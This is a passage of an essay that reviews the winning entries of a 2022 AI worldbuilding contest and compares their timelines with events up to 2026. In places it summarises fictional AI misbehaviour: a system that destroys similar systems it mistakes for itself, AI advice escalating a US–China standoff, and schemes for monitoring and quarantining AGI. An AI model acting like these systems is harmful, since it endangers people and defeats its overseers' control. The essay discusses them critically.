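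The forum critics would have picked out the 2038 event, in which AGI raises its own IQ a hundredfold and passes beyond human understanding. IQ ranks people against one another, so a score of 10,000 has no clear meaning, but the intention is clear. Czynski expected this kind of self-improvement to transform everything within months. But in Wood's world, the AGI writes teaching material so that people can follow its ideas, only 0.1% of the population opposes it, and life goes on for the remaining seven years of the timeline.

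By then the AGI is also doing things that governments used to do. In 2039 it sets up training in survival skills, and everyone over ten takes part for at least seven hours a day on 72 days a year. That adds up to at least 504 hours a year, more than a quarter of a full-time job. Wood doesn't mention a vote on the training or say what happens to people who refuse. In his answers, he lists liberty among the rights that people enjoy more fully in 2045 than they did in 2022.

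### What happened between 2022 and 2026

The Future of Life Institute asked for plausibility, not prediction, so a wrong date isn't a failure by the contest's standard. Nearly five years of Wood's timeline have now passed, and comparing them with what happened shows which parts were easy to get right.

One of Wood's entries came true between the day he submitted it and the day he published it. In May 2022 TerraUSD, one of the largest stablecoins, lost its link to the dollar and became almost worthless within days. The damage spread as Wood had written, and by the middle of July a large crypto hedge fund and two crypto lenders had collapsed. Evidence of the wiser public he also predicted is harder to find, although in 2025 the US did pass a law on the reserves that must back stablecoins. His deadlocked mid-terms were easier to predict, and they also happened when Republicans took the House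 of Representatives and Democrats kept the Senate.

The reforms in the timeline matched real events much less closely than the crises did. Iran and Israel did attack each other in 2024, but with missiles and drones instead of computer viruses. The attacks led to no commitment to prevent a recurrence, and the two countries fought a bigger war in 2025. The G7 didn't become a D16, and no US president appointed a Secretary for the Future. In Wood's timeline, more states adopt ranked-choice voting in 2025, but voters in Colorado, Idaho, Nevada and Oregon rejected it in November 2024, and more than a dozen states had banned it by the end of 2025.

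Wood's democracy figure for 2023, 6.4%, was apparently the latest that the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) had published when he wrote. The share has changed little overall since then. EIU's *Democracy Index* put it at 8.9% in 2015, 8% in 2022 and 6.6% in 2025. Much of this movement comes from a few countries crossing the threshold for the top group. The US dropped out in 2016, and France left in 2024 and returned in 2025. The simplest way to reach Wood's 9.2% in 2027 would be for the US to return, but EIU lowered its score again in 2025 and ranks it 34th.

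Wood's emissions figure is closer. UNEP's estimate for 2025 is 58.4 billion tons, give or take 5.5 billion, just under Wood's 59 billion for 2026. Wood also called his figure a record, and the datasets differ on whether 2025 set one. UNEP found a fall from 2024 that was too small to be sure of. Climate TRACE (2026), a project that tracks individual sources of emissions, found a record 60.6 billion for 2025, and the EU database behind Argus Media's figure of 55 billion also shows a record. Wood's number is well inside this range, but a 2022 forecast that assumed little change would have been too.

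The AI song came closest to arriving on schedule. Wood's timeline has a song created entirely by an AI top the charts in 2026 and start a radical new genre. A version of it turns up in his short story, *A day in the life of Patricia, 2045* (2022), as the tune that tells a woman on her 115th birthday that her great-grandson is calling. Four real songs come near it:

- In November 2025, "Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust, an AI act, led Billboard's chart of country song downloads, as Moderelli (2025) reported in *AI-Generated Song Tops Country Sales Chart*.
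- In January 2026 a partly AI-made folk-pop song led Spotify's rankings in Sweden. The country's official chart refused to list it, according to Milmo (2026), in *Partly AI-generated folk-pop hit barred from Sweden’s official charts*.
- By August "Rubberz", released by the rapper Fenix Flexin, had reached number 58 on the Hot 100, the main US singles chart. He denied that AI had made it, but Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot 100 Hit* (2026) found that a detection tool from the music generator Treblo rated it very likely to be Treblo's work.
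- On 13 November a rock ballad, "The Adult I Dreamed Of", reached number one on Melon's Top 100, the most closely watched chart in South Korea. Pyo (2026), in *AI music tops local chart*, explains that two professional songwriters wrote the words, had the AI service Suno produce the melody, arrangement and vocals, and then corrected the result.

The Korean song that topped a main chart had human lyrics, and the AI's country song topped only a minor chart. Whether Wood's event has happened therefore depends on how strictly one reads "entirely" and "hit parade". The new genre has not appeared. Moderelli found "Walk My Walk" fairly ordinary for contemporary country, and Stereogum dismissed "Rubberz" as a synthpop pastiche. This familiarity is unsurprising, since the generators learn from existing music and their songs sell through existing charts.

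Wood also left out any resistance to AI music. In reality, the Swedish chart excluded a song, and a rapper hid how he had made one of his. The Korea Music Copyright Association, which collects royalties for songwriters, has received 892 applications for AI-assisted songs and registered none. In August 2026 it published rules for accepting some of them, but it withdrew the rules after 22 days.

### AI came early

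Two of Wood's later AI milestones have already arrived, at least in part. One is the Turing test, in which an AI has to pass for a human in conversation, which he dated to 2033. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had people chat for five minutes with a human and an AI at the same time and then say which was the human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular kind of person, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Wood's version was more demanding, because his AI also had to impress its harshest critics with its common sense and its answers to moral dilemmas. A five-minute chat doesn't show whether an AI can do that, but GPT-4.5 passed an ordinary Turing test eight years before his date.

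In Wood's 2031, an AI discovers and explains DeepMath, a profound new way of looking at mathematics that soon leads to successful new theories in physics. In reality, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is a 167-year-old conjecture about a function closely tied to the prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

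The discovery came five years early, but the explanation hasn't followed. According to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), Alpöge's attempt at a version people could read ran past 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Wood assumed that discovering and explaining would go together. People can still follow his AGI of 2038, which is far beyond their understanding, only because it writes study guides to its own ideas. In his other story, *A day in the life of Asimov, 2045* (2022), an AI tutor coaxes a learner through a DeepMath problem.

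The order of events matters more than the exact dates. In Wood's timeline the alliance begins in 2023, its members are watching for dangerous projects by 2032 and enforcing rules on AGI by 2034, and the last AGI sceptic, a professor, concedes in 2036. Safety depends on the institutions being in place before AGI. Nobody has founded the alliance, but AI has already reached two of Wood's milestones, one five years early and the other eight. If AGI were early by the same margin, the professor would concede between 2028 and 2031, before the monitoring system existed.

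## How did the prize-winning entries get from 2022 to 2045?

In Wood's timeline, governments are ready for AGI because they start building an alliance in 2023. In Peace Through Prophecy, which shared the second prize, governments also improve before AGI arrives, and their improvement is the main plot. Jackson Wagner made the entry with Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley. He and Oatley discuss it in the first episode of *Imagine A World* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's podcast series on eight winning entries.

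Unlike Wood, the podcast guests covered only the main turning points in their histories, and Wagner did the same in a written summary. The eight histories below are therefore their makers' retellings, with far fewer dates than a full timeline.

### A race to govern better

Wagner's history starts in 2024, when China launches a campaign to get local governments to automate their administration with AI. Most provinces do roughly what Estonia has done and put government services online. A few go further and let AI models of the economy set some tax rates, have AI research assistants weigh the costs and benefits of policies, or combine AI with prediction markets. The experiments go better than expected, and soon governments around the world are competing to design better institutions.

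By 2045, China's central government does little beyond foreign relations and national projects, and the provinces largely run themselves. Americans still elect a Congress, but it no longer passes laws directly. It debates an index that combines measures such as life expectancy, social trust and GDP. Traders then bet on whether a proposed law would raise the index, and a law with a good forecast passes automatically if it is easy to understand and respects people's rights. The economist Robin Hanson proposed this kind of government in 2000 and called it futarchy.

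Part of the 2024 step has happened, about a year late. In March 2024 China's premier, Li Qiang, announced a national programme called AI Plus, though its main target was industry. Local governments acted in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong AI model that anyone could run for free. Futian, a district of Shenzhen, began using 70 "AI employees" for tasks such as checking documents and sending residents' complaints to the right office. In August 2025 the central government added public administration to its plans for AI Plus.

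These are the mild reforms that Wagner gave to most provinces. The bolder ones haven't happened. China outlaws most betting, which leaves little room for prediction markets, and Xi Jinping has centralised authority throughout his time in power, whereas Wagner's provinces gain more freedom.

Other governments have started to compete over automation. The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that it would use AI to help write and revise its laws, and that September Albania's prime minister made an AI system the minister for public procurement. Prediction markets have boomed in the US since 2024, but people mostly use them to bet on sport, and Congress doesn't base laws on their forecasts. In Wagner's plot, governments that automate their paperwork go on to change how they make decisions, which is a much bigger step.

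His world also has charter cities, new towns with their own laws, and he gives Próspera in Honduras as an example. But in April 2022, the month the contest closed, the Honduran congress voted to repeal the law behind Próspera, and in 2024 the country's supreme court ruled such zones unconstitutional.

### The Flash Crash War

In Wagner's timeline, better government doesn't make AI safer at first. During the 2030s, governments nationalise most of the leading AI laboratories, and some restrict access to supercomputers. But they keep deploying new systems and pay too little attention to whether those systems share human goals. This is odd, since the same governments have been getting wiser since 2024. One possible explanation is that betting markets are bad at estimating the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the winnings.

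In 2038, ambiguous military manoeuvres in the South China Sea set off a crisis between the US and China. In response, AI systems on both sides recommend a more aggressive position for their own forces. Each side's moves prompt more from the other, and forces start redeploying in threatening and sometimes bizarre ways. For about a day, each country believes the other is invading, until high-level talks end the panic.

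Wagner compares this to the flash crash of May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another helped drive US share prices down about 9% and most of the way back up in little more than half an hour. This can happen without any single system having bad goals. People at FLI shared this fear. According to Jones, in the newsletter that announced the winners, FLI's Mark Brakel had described American and Chinese drones facing off in the Taiwan Strait and firing because some of them mistook reflected light for an attack.

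In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement wouldn't have prevented the Flash Crash War, in which people make the decisions but follow the AI systems' recommendations too quickly.

In 2040 the great powers adopt the Delhi Accords, which merge all the top AI projects into one international programme on the scale of the Apollo Moon landings. The signatories control the supply of advanced chips and suppress advanced AI research outside the programme. Wagner attributes this success to the earlier reforms and contrasts it with the confused response to Covid-19. His governments act decisively because prediction markets and AI policy analysts quickly identify AI safety as the problem to solve. Without the reforms, the war might not have led to a treaty.

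He also has to explain why the country with the best AI would sign. He argues that the far future will be so strange that ideas like winning and losing no longer apply to it. He likens this to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what place they will have in it. The comparison is weak, because the US and China in 2040 would know which of them was ahead. The leading country's main reason to sign would have to be fear of extinction, which can only be enough if both governments believe that the leader's AI is as dangerous to the leader as to everyone else.

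Truly superhuman designs appear a few years after governments bring the research together, probably in the early or middle 2040s. In 2045 people and companies can rent AI of nearly human ability over the internet. A few slightly superhuman systems, with strict limits on their capacity, work on medicine and AI safety, and the most advanced designs stay in secure laboratories. Wagner's team ended the story there, before anyone knows whether the programme will succeed.

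### To Light: fear without the reforms

In Mako Yass's To Light, which won first prize, a similar international project comes from tests that reveal an AI system's intentions before its release, rather than from two decades of better government. The podcast's host gave the example of a team reporting that its new system predicts human extinction within 50 years of its release. Alarm over such results leads to a global body, the Allied World for Strong Artificial Intelligence, in which the best researchers work together in highly secure virtual spaces to build a safe AGI.

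Yass's timeline starts with these tests and credits the idea for them to FLI's worldbuilding contest, so his own entry helps save the world it describes.

In To Light, virtual reality (VR) spreads cooperation. By 2037 the average user spends almost 90% of their waking hours in VR, using something like an ordinary pair of glasses, and can meet a stranger abroad as easily as a colleague. Yass hoped this would make it hard to keep organisations separate, and wondered how an arms race could happen when everyone is effectively in the same room. But engineers at rival AI companies already live in the same cities and can call each other at any time. Contracts, secrecy and money keep their work apart, and VR would not remove those barriers.

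He was less sure about why companies would look for danger in their own products. He told the Future of Life Institute that nobody wants to die because of their own AI, but conceded that this doesn't always affect what an organisation decides. He suggested large amounts of public funding for safety work inside every AI company. He also asked for more stories about the geopolitics that gets in the way of openness and cooperation, which is the least detailed part of his own plot.

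Yass gave no year for AGI, though the ground rules require it to exist by 2040. Change is rapid once AGI exists. An AI-designed medicine called Brightmoss cures most diseases and greatly extends life, and dove-shaped drones deliver it for free. Everyone gets an equal share of humanity's future resources, and people can choose to move their minds into a sturdier form. The AGI shares people's goals and hands control back to them.

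The main remaining conflict is with a few people who refuse Brightmoss and choose to age and die. Yass thought they should be free to do so, but he considered each death a tragedy and devoted much of the later story to winning them over.

He valued the exercise for its effect on his own thinking. Before it, he saw no solution to the geopolitical problem and could only hope that companies would do the right thing. Afterwards he had one possible solution, with no guarantee that it would work.

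### Core Central: governments join because it pays

Core Central, by seven Cambridge researchers, shared the second prize with Peace Through Prophecy. Its history also starts with alarm, as several runaway-AI scares push researchers to work on controlling and understanding AI. When the podcast's host asked what one of these scares looked like, John Burden, who studies the risks of AI, offered a story from a Tom Scott YouTube video in which an AI built to enforce copyright deletes songs from people's memories. The story shows how a harmless goal can go wrong, but not what happened in Core Central.

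Researchers in this world work out the general wiring of the human brain and base a new kind of AI on it, rather than developing AGI from chatbots. They also develop a way to check what the system plans to do before it acts. Burden put AGI at about 2040. It is a single system with many semi-independent parts, called cores, that serve different countries, regions and tasks. Burden got the idea from octopuses, which have many of their nerve cells in their arms. An organisation of about 10,000 people, working with parts of the system, watches for any core that develops goals of its own.

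The core system spreads because it is useful. Living standards visibly improve in countries that use it, and leaders of neighboring countries find it hard to explain to their own people why they don't. By 2043, three years after AGI, every government in the world has built it into its administration. By comparison, the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons opened for signature in 1968, and France and China didn't join until 1992. A useful system might spread faster than a treaty that asks countries to give something up, but adopting it means letting a foreign-run system into the heart of government, and authoritarian rulers would have the most to lose. Burden agreed that dictators would probably lose out but didn't describe how anyone would get them to accept this. He also said he still wasn't sure how he felt about the imbalance between members and non-members.

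Burden gave a clearer argument for having one AGI and not several. Two very powerful systems with slightly different ideas of what is good for people could end up in conflict, as countries do, and humanity could be caught between them. Companies that want to build their own would object, and Burden said somebody would have to handle this with "proper outreach". Outreach would probably not be enough, because in 2040 those companies might be among the richest organisations in the world.

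Political union develops alongside the AI. The EU becomes more of a federation, and South America and Africa form unions that start as trading blocs. The timeline ends in 2045 with the world about to vote on a single government. This neatly handles the ground rule about the balance of power, because the US, the EU and China still balance one another on the last day of the story, even though they may cease to exist soon after.

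Henry Shevlin, another member of the team, said the seven authors first wrote their own parts and then worked out how to fit them together. He thought this made the world more realistic because it has no single clean story. It does read that way, with robot butlers, standoffs over autonomous weapons, and campaigners who want local AI systems outside the core. The drawback is that the cause of one development is often in another author's part.

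### Hall of Mirrors: nobody settles anything

The third-prize winner, Hall of Mirrors, has no treaty, and nobody reforms government. Michael Vassar started from his view that the US government had lost much of the public's trust during Covid-19 and that shared agreement about what is true had been breaking down since the 1940s. Increasingly capable AI speeds up this breakdown by isolating people in separate media worlds. Most decisions in the US become local, and only a few companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Tesla and Walmart, can still organise anything on a large scale.

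The crisis is the collapse of the dollar in the 2030s. Money moves into untraceable cryptocurrencies, so kidnapping gangs keep some of the best records of who is rich. The US gets through this because a few companies keep goods moving and the government keeps handing out newly created money. Most people end up with more debts than assets and carry on much as before. China, by contrast, has shared values and a working government, and its people live well past 100 on average.

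Vassar had a more dramatic event in mind for 2032, in which Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Donald Trump run for president and mainstream Democrats let blatant fraud put the comedian Jon Stewart in office. Vassar's teammate Matija Franklin thought this was too controversial, so they left it out. Trump's 2024 win has since made the scenario implausible, because it was his second and the US constitution doesn't let anyone be elected president a third time.

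The only AGI, DeepMind's Siren, composes music and has written a few books on carefully chosen topics. DeepMind screens the music's listeners and monitors them afterwards. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Vassar gave no date for Siren's creation. Siren has no rivals because computing is expensive, AI has become a political issue, and most people can't tell ordinary AI from AGI, so almost nobody funds AGI research outside DeepMind.

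This part of his scenario has aged worst. Several companies now compete to build AGI, with enormous funding. Vassar also made Siren the only AI in his world that could do important original mathematics. Claude, with which Alpöge found his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, meets that test, and the public can use versions of it.

### Digital Nations: a country loses its land

The other third-prize entries pay less attention to controlling AI. Digital Nations, by a team in Kenya, begins with the sea rising over Tonga, a Pacific island kingdom, and forcing most of its people to live abroad. The United Nations recognises Tonga as a state without territory, which still issues passports and can have its own currency. Other groups then ask for the same status, and by 2045 people can belong to several digital nations at once and leave when they like.

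Months later, in November 2022, Tuvalu, another Pacific island state, announced a similar plan to recreate itself online. The team didn't know about the plan until FLI told them. Since then, the legal half of the idea has gone further than the digital half. A treaty between Australia and Tuvalu, in force since 2024, recognises that Tuvalu will remain a state however rising seas affect its land, and in 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that a state wouldn't necessarily cease to exist if it lost its territory. Neither helps clubs or online communities that never had territory, but the rest of the story depends on Tonga's example helping them.

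Free trade and open borders make much of Africa richer in this world, but the population also grows quickly and inequality hardly falls. Conrad Whitaker, one of the makers, recalled that the Congo is free of extreme poverty by about 2038. If he meant the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where roughly three quarters of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in the early 2020s, that would be about twice as fast as China, which took about 34 years to almost end extreme poverty from a similar position. Whitaker credits more open economies, better government and the end of malaria.

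AGI arrives as "digital persons", which developers build on a new type of computer and bring up in nurseries, like children. Those raised under strict control turn out badly, and developers learn to give them freedom and company. Digital persons then make progress in ethics and persuade people to share wealth more equally. Whitaker and his teammate Tracey Kamande gave no date for any of this in the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World*. When the host asked what moral progress might look like, Whitaker suggested a third answer to a dilemma, one that people prefer to the existing two, and said that nobody has such answers yet. The entry therefore has digital persons solve inequality without showing how.

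Whitaker found the timeline hard because each year had to be consistent, plausible and aspirational. The team finished it "literally the day before" the deadline.

### Crossing Points: AGI as a rare machine

In FLI's episode on Crossing Points, the host says the entry won third prize, but the episode description lists it as a second-prize winner. The host must be right, because FLI offered only two second prizes and they went to Peace Through Prophecy and Core Central.

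AGI in Crossing Points is so large and expensive to run that only governments and big companies use it, under the supervision of a United Nations consortium. Vanessa Hanschke, one of the makers, told the Future of Life Institute that people forget that AI needs data centres and a great deal of energy. The expense lets the timeline explain the years after AGI without a treaty to restrict its use. That restriction may not last, because although building the most advanced AI has remained expensive, the price of using a model of any given ability has dropped steeply. An AGI that only a government can afford in 2040 might be in ordinary use by 2045.

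One of the history's two main changes is a move to meat made from plants and lab-grown cells, which a cattle disease speeds up in the 2030s. Disease does put people off meat, though not always for long. British beef sales fell sharply in 1996, when the government linked mad cow disease to a fatal illness in people, but recovered within a few years. For the move to last, the substitutes would need to be good and cheap by the time the outbreak comes.

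The second change is what the team called the manual labor revolution, in which robots take over physical work and countries expand universal basic income to support people without jobs. Elaine Czech credited a teammate, Susan Lechelt, with the historical comparison behind it. Household appliances cut domestic work from almost 60 hours a week in 1900 to 18 in 1975, which helped women take paid jobs. That precedent supports the claim that machines change who works, but it is weaker evidence about who would pay for a basic income, since the women of the 1970s moved into paid jobs.

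Peace depends on an AGI that decides where to put stockpiles and trade routes so that countries have less reason to fight. Countries soon want control over the AGI, so it sets up a simulated war in which they compete for shares in the right to update it. Nicol Ogston, the team's civil servant, came up with the simulated war, which Czech compared to the Olympic Games as a harmless outlet for national rivalry. But the Olympics haven't prevented wars, and a country that loses the simulated war still has its real army, so the team would need to explain why that country accepts the result.

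### Computing Counsel: companies fight each other

In Computing Counsel, companies accidentally cause the kind of changes that governments make deliberately in other entries. The first change is in advertising, where people use AI to filter out adverts and advertisers respond with cleverer ones. Eventually the filters win, and the internet that adverts paid for disappears. Each person's AI then collects information, presents it in the way that suits that person, and checks with other people's AIs whether a product is any good.

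In one winning entry, basic income comes from rivalry between companies. Inequality gets so bad that poor customers have nothing left to spend. Each company then lobbies for taxes and handouts that will cost its competitors slightly more than itself, hoping to win the money back as sales. Because AI advisers steer people towards good products, no company can be sure of getting the money, and they keep competing for it. Mark L., one of the entry's three makers, accepted in the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* that the process would stop if one company dominated. The plot also doesn't explain why supporters of a tax usually win, when the companies that would lose from it have as much reason to lobby against it.

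In the most serious crisis, developers try to control early AI systems by giving them an urge to shut themselves down, which takes effect unless somebody suppresses it. One system mistakes similar systems for part of itself and destroys them. Later generations are ashamed of the method, and by 2045 most people accept AIs as persons. Mark stressed that he had included the method as an example of a hasty fix and that nobody should try it.

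Mark also said that he wrote the two short stories first, with only a vague idea of the history, and that he and Natalia C. then thought up timeline events that could lead to them. Friends in their weekly art club read the draft, and Mark removed what they found most implausible. The timeline included a backlash against AI art, which he placed a year or two after the interview. The backlash had already begun by the time he spoke, and he said it was angrier than he had expected.

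### AI for the People: activists take over

Among the prize-winning entries, AI for the People is the closest to a political campaign. Chi Rainer Bornfree made it with Micah White, a co-founder of the Occupy Wall Street protests, and the illustrator J.R. Harris. In its main reform, the US and the UK start choosing lawmakers by lottery, as courts choose juries. Bornfree argued that this would make lawmakers more representative and that people learn politics by doing it. The reform is hard to pass because a parliament has to vote its own members out of their jobs. Bornfree called the change a revolution but didn't describe how it happens.

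Two further changes give people money and a reason to protect the climate:

- Anonymous hackers take apart the software of the big social networks and rebuild it as Our Time, a network designed to encourage empathy. Users can sell their own data, which gives them a kind of basic income. Asked how the company itself would make money, Bornfree wasn't sure.
- A currency based on stored carbon makes pollution more expensive. It takes its name from Klima, a real cryptocurrency in which Bornfree and White had invested, and which had lost more than 99% of its peak value by the middle of 2022. Bornfree took much of the idea from Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *The Ministry for the Future*, where the world's big central banks guarantee a minimum price. That guarantee is probably what a carbon currency most needs.

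AI implants in the brain then let people understand animals. This changes how humans see their place in nature, and many stop eating meat. The main AI servers orbit the Earth so that no country owns them. Bornfree hoped that an AI living partly in human bodies would want to keep the planet habitable. The conversation on the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* has almost no dates for these developments, and none for AGI.

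The series covered the top three prizes, so the Millennium Project, which took a fourth prize, and finalists such as Rebecca Rapple had no episode to explain the middle years of their timelines. IEEE Spectrum featured Rapple's entry in May 2022.

### Which years the makers describe

| Entry | 2020s | 2030s | AGI and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace Through Prophecy | China automates local government (2024) | Governments nationalise AI labs; Flash Crash War (2038) | Delhi Accords (2040); superhuman designs a few years later |
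| To Light | Contest produces the idea for the tests | VR takes up almost 90% of users' waking hours (2037) | Brightmoss, equal shares of wealth, mind uploading |
| Core Central | Early AI scares | Little dated | AGI (about 2040); every government joins (by 2043); vote on world government (2045) |
| Hall of Mirrors | Trust in government keeps falling | Dollar collapses | Siren stays in quarantine |
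| Digital Nations | Little dated | The Congo ends extreme poverty (about 2038) | Digital persons reduce inequality |
| Crossing Points | Little dated | Cattle disease changes diets | AGI steers trade; countries fight simulated wars |
| Computing Counsel | Backlash against AI art | Little dated | People accept AIs as persons (by 2045) |
| AI for the People | Little dated | Little dated | People talk with animals |

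Wagner is the only maker who gave an exact year in the 2020s and built the rest of the history on it. The others may have written more about that decade than this suggests, since the full timelines had to cover every year. The podcast's host usually began by asking what life is like in 2045 and then asked how the world got there, so guests had more chance to describe the end state. Still, the makers could have chosen early events when the host asked about challenges along the way, and most chose something from the late 2030s or something without a date.

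The entries differ more sharply after AGI arrives. Wagner, Vassar and the Crossing Points team restrict AGI through treaties, quarantine or high costs, so people and governments still cause most of what happens afterwards. In To Light, Core Central and Digital Nations, AGI is widely available and causes the largest changes within a few years. The makers describe daily life most vividly in the years after AGI, and they also tend to have an AI solve the problems. Whitaker's digital persons, for example, work out how to share wealth. Yass doesn't claim to know exactly how equal shares of the future would work, but says people need to figure it out "very soon".

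## Which events recur, and why?

Yass's equal shares and Wood's citizens' dividend both give people money whether or not they work. Overlaps like this appear throughout the nine histories described so far. The table below lists ten of them, plus the arrival of AGI, which every entry had to include.

| Event | Entries | Where and when | Did FLI ask for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | 9 of 9 | Wood (by 2036), Core Central (about 2040), no clear date in the other seven | Yes, as a ground rule |
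| People get money without working | 6 of 9 | Wood (from 2024), To Light, Hall of Mirrors, Crossing Points, Computing Counsel, AI for the People | Partly, in a question about wealth |
| Countries set up an AI accord or agency | 5 of 9 | Wood (2034), Peace Through Prophecy (2040), To Light, Core Central, Crossing Points | Partly, in a question about keeping AGI safe |
| A warning event moves governments to act on AI or war | 4 of 9 | Wood (2023 to 2028), Peace Through Prophecy (2038), To Light, Core Central | No |
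| People live much longer | 4 of 9 | Wood (2031 to 2039), To Light, Core Central, Hall of Mirrors | Partly, in a question about life expectancy |
| Energy becomes clean or nearly free, or climate change ends | 4 of 9 | Wood (fusion 2028, carbon removal 2034), Peace Through Prophecy, Hall of Mirrors, AI for the People | Partly, in a question about a problem AI had solved |
| Countries find new ways to choose lawmakers or judge laws | 4 of 9 | Peace Through Prophecy (from 2024), Wood (2025), Core Central, AI for the People | Partly, in a question about a new institution |
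| Virtual or augmented reality becomes part of daily life | 4 of 9 | Peace Through Prophecy (2030s), To Light (2037), Wood (2041 to 2044), Hall of Mirrors | Partly, in a question about a technology other than AI |
| Many people, or all, give up meat from animals | 3 of 9 | Crossing Points (2030s), Wood (2037), AI for the People | No |
| Cryptocurrency changes the economy | 3 of 9 | Wood (2022), Hall of Mirrors (2030s), AI for the People | No |
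| People accept AIs as persons | 2 of 9 | Computing Counsel (by 2045), Digital Nations | No |

These nine are about 6% of the 144 entries, and eight of them won the top prizes, so anything the judges liked will look more common here than it was in the contest. Only Wood's history comes from a complete timeline, so an event missing from one of the others may just not have been mentioned. Wood's entry has nine of the ten optional events, while the other eight average fewer than four. He likes marvels and had 48 events to fill, which explains some of the gap, but the counts are probably still too low.

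In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *What if AI-enabled life extension allowed some people to live forever?*, host Guillaume Riesen told his guest, Yass, that "a lot of the worlds" FLI received for the contest had some form of basic income.

### AGI by the deadline

Burden dates AGI to about 2040, the latest the ground rules allowed. A late date makes sense because a writer has to explain why the world is still recognisable in each year between AGI and 2045. Wagner may even have missed the 2040 deadline. His summary gives no date for the first AGI, and truly superhuman designs appear only a few years after 2040. In his 2045, the public can rent near-human AI and systems that are superhuman at a narrow range of tasks.

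The entrants' real forecasts were much further apart. Vassar expects AGI to come far more slowly than in his story. In the Future of Life Institute's *What if narrow AI fractured our shared reality?*, he said that letting AGI out of quarantine would be safe only after thousands of years' worth of philosophical progress, and that fitting this into 20 years was "laughable". Yass expects AGI about four years after self-driving cars. Both included AGI by 2040 because the contest required it, so the AGI row, with nine out of nine, is the least informative in the table.

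The ban on major wars probably made small ones more common. FLI wanted two events for each year, and a small or narrowly avoided war gives a writer one to list. Wood has North and South Korea exchange missiles and then reconcile, and Wagner has the Flash Crash War, in which a few ships sink. These details come from a reader's notes on the top three entries, published by BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses.

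### Answers to FLI's questions

The question sheet explains more of the table than the ground rules do. The first question, as quoted on dw2, includes the phrase "how has your world ensured that AGI has at least so far remained safe". The words "your world" make an international body the natural answer, and Wood's reply begins with a global AGI safety project.

Still, four of the nine entrants gave other answers. Vassar leaves AGI with one company, and Whitaker's developers raise it like a child. Mark L.'s developers try giving it an urge to self-destruct, and Bornfree's world keeps the main servers in orbit. The five accords are therefore some evidence that entrants believed in international control of AI, but the evidence is weak because FLI had more or less asked how the world achieved it.

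Basic income is a stranger case. FLI asked how wealth was distributed, and six entries have people receive money without working, but for six different reasons:

- In Wood's timeline, governments copy a South Korean trial.
- In Computing Counsel, companies lobby for taxes that will hurt their rivals.
- In AI for the People, a social network pays its users for their data.
- In Hall of Mirrors, the US government hands out newly created money.
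- In Crossing Points, robots take over physical work and states step in.
- In To Light, humanity divides up its future resources.

If the entrants had reasoned forward from a common view of the economy, at least two of these six causes should match. The lack of overlap suggests that they chose the result first and then looked for a way to reach it, as Aguirre wanted. Six causes would be a good reason to think the result likely if they were independent predictions, but each entrant needed only one cause and was free to invent it.

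Four entries have drugs or medicine that extend life dramatically, although the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which asked for life-expectancy figures, didn't require large increases. Yass, one of the makers, told FLI that real life extension would probably take several treatments, but that a story has to combine them into one.

### What people were reading in 2022

Cryptocurrency and the metaverse, a shared virtual world, probably recur because many people were talking about them in the winter of 2021–22. Bitcoin reached a record price in November 2021, less than two months before the contest opened, and cryptocurrency appears in three entries although FLI didn't ask about it. Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021 to promote the metaverse. Vassar's team mentions the metaverse in the summary that Wagner quotes in his guide to the finalists, and in Wood's 2044 data point, people spend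 38% of their waking time in one.

Some entrants had also read the same books. Yass named Terra Ignota, a series of novels by the historian Ada Palmer, as an inspiration, and its dove-shaped drones appear in his To Light. The series is also listed among the works mentioned in the Future of Life Institute's episode on Peace Through Prophecy, *What if new governance mechanisms helped us coordinate?* (2023). Yass recommended a book about hidden motives by Robin Hanson, who proposed the futarchy used in Wagner's entry. Wagner compared Vassar's pessimism about institutions to Hanson's.

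Burden and his Core Central teammate Henry Shevlin both credited Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent machines look after a rich society. Their team wrote something quite close to that. In the Future of Life Institute's *What if AI enabled us to communicate with animals?*, Bornfree recalled coming across the contest and a book by Max Tegmark, the institute's president, while researching AI.

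Six of the nine entries came from people already involved in discussions about AI risk or the far future. Wood had written a book on the subject, and Wagner and Yass were posting on the Effective Altruism Forum. Vassar had been president of the Singularity Institute, one of the first organisations to work on the dangers of AI. The Cambridge team works at two centres that study AI and existential risk, and Mark L. thought he had seen the contest on an AI alignment forum. All four warning events come from these six entries. The other three teams were a group in Kenya, the makers of Crossing Points, and the activists behind AI for the People. None of them described an AI event that frightened governments, though the flooding of Tonga, which leads the United Nations to recognise a state without land, is a similar climate event.

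Six entries and three entries are too few to prove anything, but this is the pattern we would expect if people in those circles had picked up the idea of a warning event from one another.

The change in meat eating looks more like independent agreement, since three entries reach it by unrelated causes. Cultivated meat gets cheap in Wood's timeline, cattle fall ill in Crossing Points, and people talk to animals in AI for the People. But safe AGI doesn't plausibly depend on this change, so these entrants probably share a hope. The two entries with AI persons are a similar case, though in Wood's timeline the AGI explains in 2037 that it is not sentient. Of the events FLI didn't ask for, only the warning event has much to do with how the world survives AGI.

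### Why a hopeful story needs a scare

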